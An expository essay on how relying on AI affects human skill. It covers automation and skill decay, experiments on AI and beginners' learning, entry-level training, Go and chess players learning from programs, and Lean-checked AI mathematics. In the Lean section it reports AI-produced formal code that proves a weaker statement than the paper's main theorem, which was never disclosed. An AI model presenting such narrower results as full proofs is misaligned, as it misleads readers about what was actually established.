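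A misleading AI is more dangerous than an unavailable one because the owner gets no sign that she needs to step in. Bainbridge noticed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Even if the agent is always available, the owner can only catch a bad quote if she knows what ingredients cost and how long her staff take to prepare a meal. If that knowledge fades, each check becomes less useful, which gives her another reason to stop checking.

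Bainbridge's account of how knowledge develops suggests that the ability to judge work is hard to separate from the ability to do it, although in some fields people may be able to keep only the first, as food critics do. The owner knows how long a meal takes because she has cooked for large parties. If she stops cooking and pricing, what she knows will also go out of date.

Preserving skill does not guarantee better results. In Di Santi and Florida's simulations, a person and an AI together did no better than the stronger of the two alone, even when the person's skill did not fade. They did better only after the researchers added a term that let the person's skill contribute to the joint result. This follows from the simulation's design, but the point applies to agents as well. An expert who cannot shape an agent's work can use her skill only to reject or repair it afterwards.

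People may also mind losing a skill they rarely need. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She thought that people feel differently about the job when they know they can take over. Otherwise, it is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility.

One person's loss of a skill matters less when others still have it. The bakery owner can forget how to price a large job as long as her accountant remembers, but accountants may forget too if they hand over the same work. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about the automated plants of her time. The plants were monitored by people who had once run them by hand, and were "riding on their skills", which later operators would have no chance to acquire.

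## How beginners learn, or fail to learn, when AI does the work

Bainbridge worried about later operators who would never have learned to run a plant by hand, and so would have no such skill to lose. Skill formation means learning a skill for the first time, and AI can hinder it without making anyone worse at anything. An endoscopist with 28 years of experience can rely on detection software and still remember how to search a bowel without it, but a trainee who has had the software since the first day has never searched without it and may not realise that anything is missing.

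Suppose the bakery owner's accountant asks a trainee to work out how much value the bakery's equipment lost this year. A new oven cost $12,000 and should last ten years, so she enters $1,200. Her total doesn't match the accountant's. After half an hour she notices that the bakery bought the oven at the start of October, so this year's accounts should include only three months of the oven's loss in value, or $300. She will probably check purchase dates from then on. An agent could have produced the right total in seconds, and she would have had no reason to think about dates.

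### Why effort teaches

Her half-hour was useful for several reasons. She had to recall the rule for spreading a cost over several years, and recalling something strengthens the memory more than rereading it does. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) cites a review of 50 classroom experiments that found consistent benefits from this kind of retrieval. She also had to produce an answer herself, which is harder than recognising one that looks right, and her mistake showed her what she had misunderstood.

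Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make people do worse during practice but remember more later, such as spreading practice over several days or mixing different kinds of problem. This is a problem for designers of helpful tools, because making a task easier may remove the part people learn from.

Beginners learn nothing useful from some difficulties. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning an unfamiliar code library, a collection of ready-made code for a particular purpose. In a pilot study, several people without AI got stuck on details of the programming language that were unrelated to the library. Shen and Tamkin added hints about those details before the main experiment, and participants presumably lost no practice that mattered.

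Beginners can also get too little help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which AI feedback either told them what to change or only asked questions to make them reflect. Students who got direct advice had about three times the odds of revising their work. Questions alone may be of little use to beginners who do not yet know what a good answer looks like.

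### Assisted performance and unassisted ability

Fan separates several things that people tend to run together when they ask whether AI helps beginners. The help offered (Z) is how the AI is set up, for instance whether it gives answers, hints or comments on the person's own attempt. The thinking the person actually does (A) includes planning, producing an answer, checking it and correcting it. The output (Y) is what they hand in. Their ability without AI is K₀ at the start and K₁ after a period of use, and learning is the difference:

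ΔK = K₁ − K₀

The table applies this to three trainees, with made-up scores out of 100.

| Trainee | Help offered (Z) | Thinking done (A) | Work handed in (Y) | Ability before (K₀) | Ability after (K₁) | Learning (ΔK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands in whatever the agent produces | An agent | Very little | 95 | 40 | 43 | 3 |
| Prepares the accounts, then has the agent look for mistakes | An agent | Most of it | 95 | 40 | 65 | 25 |
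| Works without AI | None | All of it | 60 | 40 | 55 | 15 |

If an accountant judges trainees by the work they hand in, the one who learned least looks as good as the one who learned most. Both used the same AI agent but learned different amounts, so an employer or software company cannot be sure how much thinking people will do with the help it chooses to offer. The only way to find out what they learned is to test them without the AI, preferably after a delay and on problems they have not seen.

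*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Fan, 2026) covers millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It reports that students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and that their results rose when they were unsupervised but fell on later supervised tests. A school that looked only at the unsupervised results would have thought its students were improving. The study was not an experiment, and other changes in those years may have affected the results.

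### Experiments in which beginners learned less

In an experiment with nearly a thousand maths students at a high school in Turkey, practice grades went up and exam grades went down (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). According to The Hechinger Report, teachers first went over a topic the class had already covered. Each class was randomly assigned to practise the same problems with a plain chatbot, a tutor version of the chatbot, or no AI, and the students then took a test. They did this four times in the autumn of 2023, with 90 minutes of practice on a different topic each time.

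Both versions used GPT-4, but the tutor version gave teacher-designed hints and was meant not to give away solutions. Practice grades were 48% higher with the plain chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. When the students no longer had AI, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI (for example, about 50 out of 100 instead of 60). The tutor group had no detectable loss.

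The tutor result is encouraging, but it also shows that practice grades reveal little about how much students learn. Students with the tutor more than doubled their practice grades, then did about as well on the exam as students who had only their notes and textbook. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. They studied one school, where students were reviewing material they had already been taught, so the effect on a new topic could be larger or smaller.

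Shen and Tamkin tested 52 adults, mostly professional or freelance software developers, who had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a chatbot able to write complete, correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged about 50% and the other group 67%, though the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four people in the other group did not.

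The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them. Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the AI.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
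| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people who learned least were also the slowest. They were active, sending the AI 5 to 15 messages each, but most of those messages asked it to solve a problem for them. The groups are too small to say much about any one of them, especially the top group, which had only two people.

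*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) also looked at whether people gave up. The researchers recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. In the first two experiments, people worked on fraction problems for about 15 minutes. Some had a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had the solutions and would give one if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems, which people could skip. The third experiment used reading questions instead.

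| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, on fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, on fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, on reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but anyone with AI could pass by copying answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on a test everyone took beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant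 (p = 0.239). If AI had no effect on skipping, a difference at least that large would still arise about 24% of the time.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that people did somewhat worse after using AI, and weaker evidence that they gave up more often. Most of these adults had presumably learned fractions at school, so the fraction experiments may have measured practising an old skill more than learning a new one. Liu and colleagues argue that such skills matter even though a calculator can do fractions, because people need them to learn algebra.

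The researchers in these experiments tested people within minutes, whereas Barcaui waited 45 days. In this trial, 120 Brazilian business students had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Barcaui let half of them use ChatGPT and told the other half not to use any AI. On a surprise test, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly and the other group 68.5%.

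The ChatGPT group also studied less, averaging 3.2 hours compared with 5.8 for the group without AI. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in test scores fell from 11 percentage points to 6.5, so part of the harm may have come from stopping early. Only 85 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the group without AI had actually avoided it. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. If some of Barcaui's students did the same, the real gap could be larger.

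Barcaui also argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the data cannot show this because nobody tested the students at the start of the 45 days. Barcaui drew the paper's forgetting curves by assuming that both groups began with perfect knowledge. The ChatGPT group may instead have learned less to begin with and forgotten it at the same rate.

### Experiments in which beginners learned more

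Other beginners have learned more with an ordinary chatbot than without one. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a 500-word essay. Some could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open, while the others could use only ordinary sources such as Wikipedia and the library website. Staff watched both groups.

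Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without it straight afterwards, and 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher on another test a week later. The first gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. Only about 70% of the students with access used AI, so the gain for those who did may have been larger.

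Contractor and Reyes suggest that AI helped by changing how students spent their time. Both groups worked for about the same amount of time, but students with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and looking things up. They also enjoyed the task more. They most often asked the AI to explain something.

The students wrote another essay a week later without AI, and those who had used it in the first session did better by 0.24 standard deviations. The essay results are less certain than the test results. In the July 2026 version of the paper, essay quality hardly changed while students had AI, but the October version reports an improvement of 0.34 standard deviations. The immediate test gain was almost the same in both versions.

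People seem to learn particularly well when the AI comments on something they have done. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people practised comforting an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Each had three text conversations of about four minutes each. Between conversations, some received an AI coach's comments on what they had written, some watched two short videos by a human coach, some got both, and some got neither.

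The videos improved people's scores by 0.55 standard deviations, the AI coach by 0.98 and the two together by 1.26, compared with the group that got neither. About 22% of the people with the AI coach improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 3% of those with no coaching. People used a complete phrase the AI coach had recommended in only 1.3% of conversations, so they had not simply memorised its suggestions.

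Kumar and colleagues had a language model score the conversations on the same six habits that the coach taught, such as asking questions and not giving unwanted advice, so people may partly have learned what raised their scores. But when 150 other people compared pairs of conversations, they tended to prefer the ones with higher scores, so the habits do seem to matter. The study covered only one session, and nobody tested whether the improvement lasted or helped in conversations with a real friend.

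The coaching also gave people feedback they could not easily have got alone. After their conversations, 87% thought they had shown at least quite a bit of understanding, but by the model's scoring only 9% had. Without that feedback, they might have practiced without improving and stayed just as confident.

The largest trial lasted whole terms. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let teachers of 55 classes, with 7,200 students in total, design their own AI tools. The researchers then randomly assigned each class to use the tools immediately or wait a term. Some teachers built coaches that answered questions with questions, some built tools that supplied unlimited practice problems, and some had students interview simulated customers or managers. Most required students to attempt a problem before seeing the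 answer.

On supervised exams without AI, students in classes with the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than expected from earlier terms and the other classes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The researchers could not tell which designs worked. The teachers had also thought a lot about how their students learn, which may explain some of the gain. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a benefit in another experiment, with 334 university students. Having a tutor did not make them read less.

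### How people used the AI, and why

Most of these researchers think the results depend on who does the thinking. People learn less when AI produces the answer and more when it explains something or responds to their own attempt. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students who had AI write for them handed in better essays at first, but that advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. Students who used AI as a tutor scored higher than the group without AI on both the immediate and later tests. But only 9% of the AI users, perhaps seven people, had AI write for them.

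A more serious problem is that people chose how to use the AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the people with access said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had access. The people who had access but said they did not use it solved 89%. Neither of these last two groups used AI, so AI cannot explain the difference between them. The people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, which a pretest of three easy problems could not reveal. Those who asked for hints may have differed from the rest in the same way, so their scores do not show that hints protected them.

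In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) randomly varied the price of AI help. Their 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order, and some could pay a small part of their bonus to have a simulated AI place one object. Between the first and last rounds, both without AI, people who had never had help available improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with help displacing practice, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and all three groups were equally accurate at the end.

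People who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, but that was again their own choice. Bastani and colleagues' comparison of the two chatbots is stronger evidence because the students did not choose which one they got. It shows that the design of the help matters, but it does not directly measure how much thinking each student did.

Differences in instructions and pay may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for how well they did. Shen and Tamkin paid developers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. Liu and colleagues told people that wrong answers would not affect their pay. People may have used the AI for whatever the researchers seemed to want. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments varied the reward for learning.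 If it is right, beginners may learn less at work, where employers mostly want the job finished.

Study time probably matters too. Barcaui's students could stop whenever they had enough for a presentation, and those with ChatGPT stopped much sooner. Contractor and Reyes's students had the same 35 minutes with or without AI, and spent about the same time learning. People could learn more per minute with an AI tool and still end up knowing less if they study for half as long.

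None of these experiments gave beginners an agent that worked alone and returned a finished result. The four developers who had the chatbot write all their code came closest. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because participants using the chatbot at least had to work out what to ask. Some spent several minutes on a single question, rereading the task and rewriting what they had typed, and that may have taught them something. The argument is plausible, but most of the experiments were very short. People who use an agent for months might either fall further behind or learn to use it better.

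Records of everyday use are much larger, but they do not show whether people learned. Anthropic classified 574,740 conversations between students and its chatbot, and in about 47% the student asked for something and took the result with little discussion. Some of those students may have skipped the work, and others may have studied the answer closely. Companies can watch millions of people use the skills they already have (the stock), but they hardly ever find out whether beginners are forming new ones. Fan calls this the stock–formation gap. Fan does not claim that AI is reducing skill across the population, only that nobody is measuring whether it is.

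### Apprenticeship and entry-level work

Many people learn a trade by doing useful work that is too simple for the experts, as the accountant's trainee did with the oven. They get this work because someone needs it done, not as a training exercise, so the opportunity to learn can disappear without anyone deciding to stop training people.

Matt Beane reported a similar problem among trainee surgeons in 2019, as summarised in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026). In ordinary surgery, the expert needs help, and trainees learn by giving it. Surgical robots let the expert control the procedure from a console, so trainees had less to do during operations, although the robots did not replace the surgeon and no trainee lost a job. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and only some trainees found other ways to learn.

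Economists have begun to model the same problem in offices. As Fan explains, Enrique Ide (2025) and others describe how automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors acquire tacit skill, which people learn through experience and find hard to write down. An illustration with made-up figures, much cruder than these models, shows why a firm might stop training people even if it still needs experts.

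Suppose a trainee accountant costs $60,000 a year in pay and supervision, and her routine work is worth $50,000. After three years she is fully trained, and if she stays, she will earn the firm $100,000 more than it pays her. Half of trainees leave then, so the firm expects to gain an average of $50,000 per trainee after training. Now suppose an AI agent can do the same routine work for $5,000 a year.

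| | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of her routine work each year | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Pay and supervision each year | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of training her for three years | $30,000 | $165,000 |
| What the firm expects to gain afterwards | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Overall result for the firm | $20,000 gain | $115,000 loss |

An accounting firm that stops hiring trainees loses nothing right away, because it can still hire accountants trained by other firms. But every other firm can make the same plan. Training a beginner might be worthwhile overall, since she would earn more and so would any firm that later employed her, but the firm that trains her gets only part of that benefit.

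The conclusion depends on the trainee being able to do only what the agent does. If she can use the agent to do more valuable work in her first year, firms may be more willing to hire her. The agent might also become good enough to do the experts' work, and the firm would then need fewer experts. The danger is greatest when AI can do the work beginners learn from but firms still need experts to do or check the rest.

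Fan cites some early evidence that junior hiring has declined at firms that adopted AI, from studies by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). Ide's argument would predict this decline, but firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways, and some might have cut back anyway. Hiring figures also don't measure skills, and if too few people are learning, a shortage of experienced staff would take years to show up. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) nevertheless describes an emerging "skill pipeline problem" in software development.

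Juniors who do get hired may still learn from working with AI. Yao describes a study of a call centre where an AI assistant helped staff answer customers. When the assistant broke down, staff who had used it still handled conversations faster than they had before it was introduced. They had apparently learned from it, although they would probably have improved with experience anyway. They also stayed in the conversation while using the assistant, so they saw every suggestion and how the customer responded.

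Yao's own study followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, and instead looked for signs of it, such as people solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, people who showed these signs more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain. There was no clear link among people who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that those who qualify use AI to help them practise, while many others use it in place of practice. The signs are ambiguous, however, because a programmer who has improved without AI will also solve more problems at the first attempt.

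In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which Yao also describes, an AI assistant improved the documents people drafted with it. Afterwards, on a task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly. The researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. A partner who saw only the drafts they wrote with AI might have had trouble telling which juniors had learned.

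## What people can learn from finished results alone

A partner in a law firm can usually judge a junior's draft because the partner has spent years writing such documents. Mollick hoped that people who commission work from AI could become similarly good judges of its output. In *On Working with Wizards* he also worried about how anyone could train people to verify results in a field they have not mastered, when the AI keeps them from mastering it.

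His experience with Concord supports the worry more than the hope. He knew enough about research to find some of the program's flaws, but he left the remaining bugs for a software engineer, and wrote in One Useful Thing that this was one reason the world may need more programmers. He could judge the program about as well as his own practice had prepared him to. But an hour with one program is weak evidence of what someone could learn from several years of results.

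### Judging work without doing it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think people can learn to judge a practice without taking part in it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a specialist's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work as specialists do. Someone with only interactional expertise in physics can follow an argument between physicists and judge who has the better case, but could not build their detectors.

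Collins himself is the best-known example. He spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In one test, he and one of these physicists each answered the same seven technical questions, and nine other specialists tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven of the specialists could not decide and two picked Collins. Collins, Evans and two colleagues also asked colour-blind people to pretend to have normal colour vision, and people without perfect pitch to pretend to have it. The colour-blind people were much more convincing. They had heard people talk about colour all their lives, whereas hardly anyone grows up hearing much about perfect pitch.

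On this account, people acquire interactional expertise through years of conversation with practitioners, who correct their mistakes and mention things that nobody writes down. Reading technical papers alone is not enough. It gives people what Collins and Evans call primary source knowledge, which they warn can feel like expertise. In 1996, for example, a journal published a paper reporting evidence of gravitational waves. An outsider had no reason to treat it differently from any other paper, but the physicists Collins knew ignored it because they had long since stopped believing its author's claims.

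Someone who only receives finished work is much like that outsider. After seeing a hundred catering quotes from her agent, the bakery owner would know what a quote normally looks like and might notice one that was oddly cheap. She would not know which jobs tend to go wrong, though caterers who have lost money on them could tell her.

She could also ask the agent about its quotes. It has learned from a great deal of caterers' writing, but it has never catered a wedding, and its account of its own work may be wrong. A version of Collins's test, with working caterers as the judges, could measure how well these conversations teach her to talk like a caterer, but she could pass it and still miss a bad number in a quote.

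### Go players and superhuman programs

Professional Go players had to learn from an AI's finished work earlier than most people. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. It played moves without giving reasons, and expert commentators at first thought some were mistakes.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, analyzes more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a Go program much stronger than any person estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's move would have given a 52% chance and the player's move gave 49%, the player's move was three percentage points worse.

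The quality of players' decisions had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also left familiar sequences more often, and their new moves tended to be better than those of earlier years. Tournament players are not allowed to consult a program during a game, so they improved over the years at playing without AI.

Some of the improvement in professional Go players' moves may come from memory. In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied 749,190 professional moves and found the largest improvement early in the game, where players can make most use of memorised sequences. The early game is also the most uncertain part, so players may have gained judgement there too. Novel moves don't show whether players relied on memory or judgement, because a player could have seen a move in a Go program at home even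 if no one had played it in a recorded game.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so players could learn from it only by studying its games. From late 2017 they also had free programs such as Leela Zero. These programs show several possible moves in any position, the estimated chance of winning with each, and the moves likely to follow. A player who would have moved elsewhere can enter that move, see how the program replies and watch the estimate fall, then go back and try another.

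In an earlier paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Shin, Jin Kim and Minkyung Kim compared the effect of seeing only an AI's moves with that of also seeing its evaluations. They found that players' decisions improved when they could see the evaluations, and that the moves alone were not enough. This is some of the best evidence that people need to question an AI to learn much from it, though nobody assigned players to either condition. Few AlphaGo games were public at first, and players needed time to absorb them, so some of the later improvement may have come from slowly learning from the moves.

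Professional Go players learned something from AlphaGo's moves alone. They copied several of its openings from game records, including an early corner invasion that teachers had long discouraged. They could see that the invasion worked before they could explain when it would fail, and trying out the alternatives was one way to find out.

The Go program Leela Zero gives no verbal explanations, and its calculations are as opaque as those of any other neural network. Players still learned from it because they could try as many moves as they liked and see how it responded. People who want to learn from a system may therefore need its responses to their own ideas more than they need to see inside it.

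### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Lisa Schut and colleagues tried a more direct approach in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They worked with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. They wanted to extract any ideas it had found that people lacked and teach them to strong players.

Researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that were consistently stronger along the preferred lines. They treated these patterns as candidate concepts. To find new concepts, they kept the patterns that AlphaZero's games accounted for better than human games did. They then trained a weaker network on positions that illustrated each concept, and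 kept the concept only if that network chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions of the same kind.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve a set of positions based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four solved a larger share of the new positions, with gains of about 6 to 42 percentage points.

The experiment had only four participants and no comparison group, so any improvement could have come from familiarity with odd positions rather than from learning the new concepts. Each grandmaster also saw so few puzzles that one or two lucky guesses would noticeably change the score. Still, the experiment suggests that experts can pick up an idea from examples without anyone putting it into words.

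The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, so they came about as close as anyone to learning from finished results alone. But the researchers had chosen those results by looking inside the network and testing which examples another network could learn from. A person who commissions work gets whatever examples the jobs happen to produce. The grandmasters also drew on what they already knew about chess. A beginner wouldn't know enough to find the same quiet queen move surprising.

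### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Chess players can be unsure whether they have understood a move, and even whether it was the best one. Mathematicians can now be completely certain that a proof is correct without being any closer to understanding it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. About 45% came with code in Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems can write theorems and proofs for a computer to check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

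A small program called the kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, adds in *Lean* that people can export a proof and check it with independent software, which protects them against a bug in the kernel. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how often the AI has been right before. In the earlier checking model, d is close to 1 for mistakes in the reasoning.

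The guarantee covers the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. Xena gives the example of an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version written for natural numbers is false.

Giving Lean a false statement by mistake is harmless in practice, because Lean would reject every attempted proof. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Lean would accept its proof, and a reader who checked only that the proof was accepted would believe the AI had proved more than it had.

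Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never said otherwise. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes a similar gap in December's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean checked one counterexample, which is enough for a disproof, but the papers also state that there are infinitely many.

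Somebody therefore has to read the statement, which can be a large job. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, in Lean. The definitions behind the statement take up around 5,600 lines, and Xena reports no known case of anyone checking all of them carefully. Running the check can also be hard. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and a mathematician the company asked to examine it ran out of computer memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

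Once people have read the statement and run the check, they can rely on the theorem without reading its proof. They have much better reason to trust it than the bakery owner has to trust a quote, because she cannot write down in advance, in a form a computer could check, what would make the quote right.

### What proofs are for

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way of doing it. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through a huge number of cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought this had little to do with doubt about the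 result and instead reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof".

As a young man, the mathematician William Thurston proved one theorem after another about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers. His papers recorded the results but did little to pass on how he thought. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. Some had heard that he was leaving little in it to solve. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent far more time explaining his way of thinking, and many people joined in.

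An AI model can empty a field of researchers much faster than Thurston did. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the Lean code is 17.4 million lines long. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish, and would mostly learn that each line follows from earlier ones.

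Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI and sympathetic to putting all of mathematics into Lean. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, they warn that rushing the effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

### How mathematicians come to understand an AI's proof

A complete proof has an advantage over most commissioned work because it includes every step needed to justify its conclusion. Mollick's travel map, by contrast, shows a time without showing why the model chose it. A proof may still omit how the AI found the idea and why anyone would expect it to work.

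Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the day after OpenAI's October release, hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She found the proof so badly written, with irrelevant citations and claims scattered all over the paper, that she thought nobody could read it without AI help.

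She asked the AI model Astra what one central construction in the proof was supposed to achieve, and it assembled an answer from claims in different parts of the paper. Go players do something similar with analysis programs. She knew what to ask because she knew what any proof of the conjecture would have to contain, and she could tell that the construction was unlike the ones her field had used. She still thought there might be a proof based on a more natural construction. OpenAI had already promised better explanations and citations in future releases when it announced this one in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

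People can sometimes understand a finished AI proof quickly. Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) reports that an AI system proved a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009 about the limits of quantum computers, and that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

Another proof, from 23 November, allows a day-by-day comparison. Both Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can compute the determinant efficiently even for large grids, but the new proofs show that any method of computing the permanent with additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the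 grid's size.

In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), posted the next day on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explained what the theorem states and why it matters. On the same day, Aaronson said in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the Lean check went well beyond what a journal would demand. He added that he understood little of the proofs so far, though he could see that the two had a similar shape. Both experts were certain of the result before they could have taught the argument.

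Daniel Lowengrub learned the VP ≠ VNP proof from finished papers alone, and after six days, by 29 November, he could teach it. His *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof* (2026) reduces the argument to one theorem that links the size of a calculation to a simple property of networks, then works through the proof of that theorem. He had thought about the problem as a graduate student, which must have helped a great deal.

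The minimum-spanning-tree problem is an example of people doing more than reading a finished result. If a region has many towns, and each possible road between two of them has a price, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects every town. Researchers had long had one method whose running time was very nearly proportional to the size of the network, and another whose running time was exactly proportional but which relied on random choices. They had looked for decades for a method with exactly proportional running time and no randomness.

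Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method in November 2026. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they say that AI produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the ideas carefully, then simplify and clarify them. It is hard to simplify an argument without some sense of which parts it depends on, so their simplification is better evidence of understanding than a successful Lean check would be.

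Simplifying a proof is not conclusive evidence of understanding it, because people can tidy individual steps without seeing why the whole argument works. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked people to use Lean to check a theorem that had nearly driven him crazy. A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof, and de Moura notes that they did so without fully understanding it. People can also build on a theorem without knowing its proof. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on a neighbouring problem, already cites Khanna, Putterman and Song's result.

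A harder test would be whether the three could use the AI's ideas to solve a problem the AI had not solved. Thurston similarly judged his own explanations by what other people went on to do with them.

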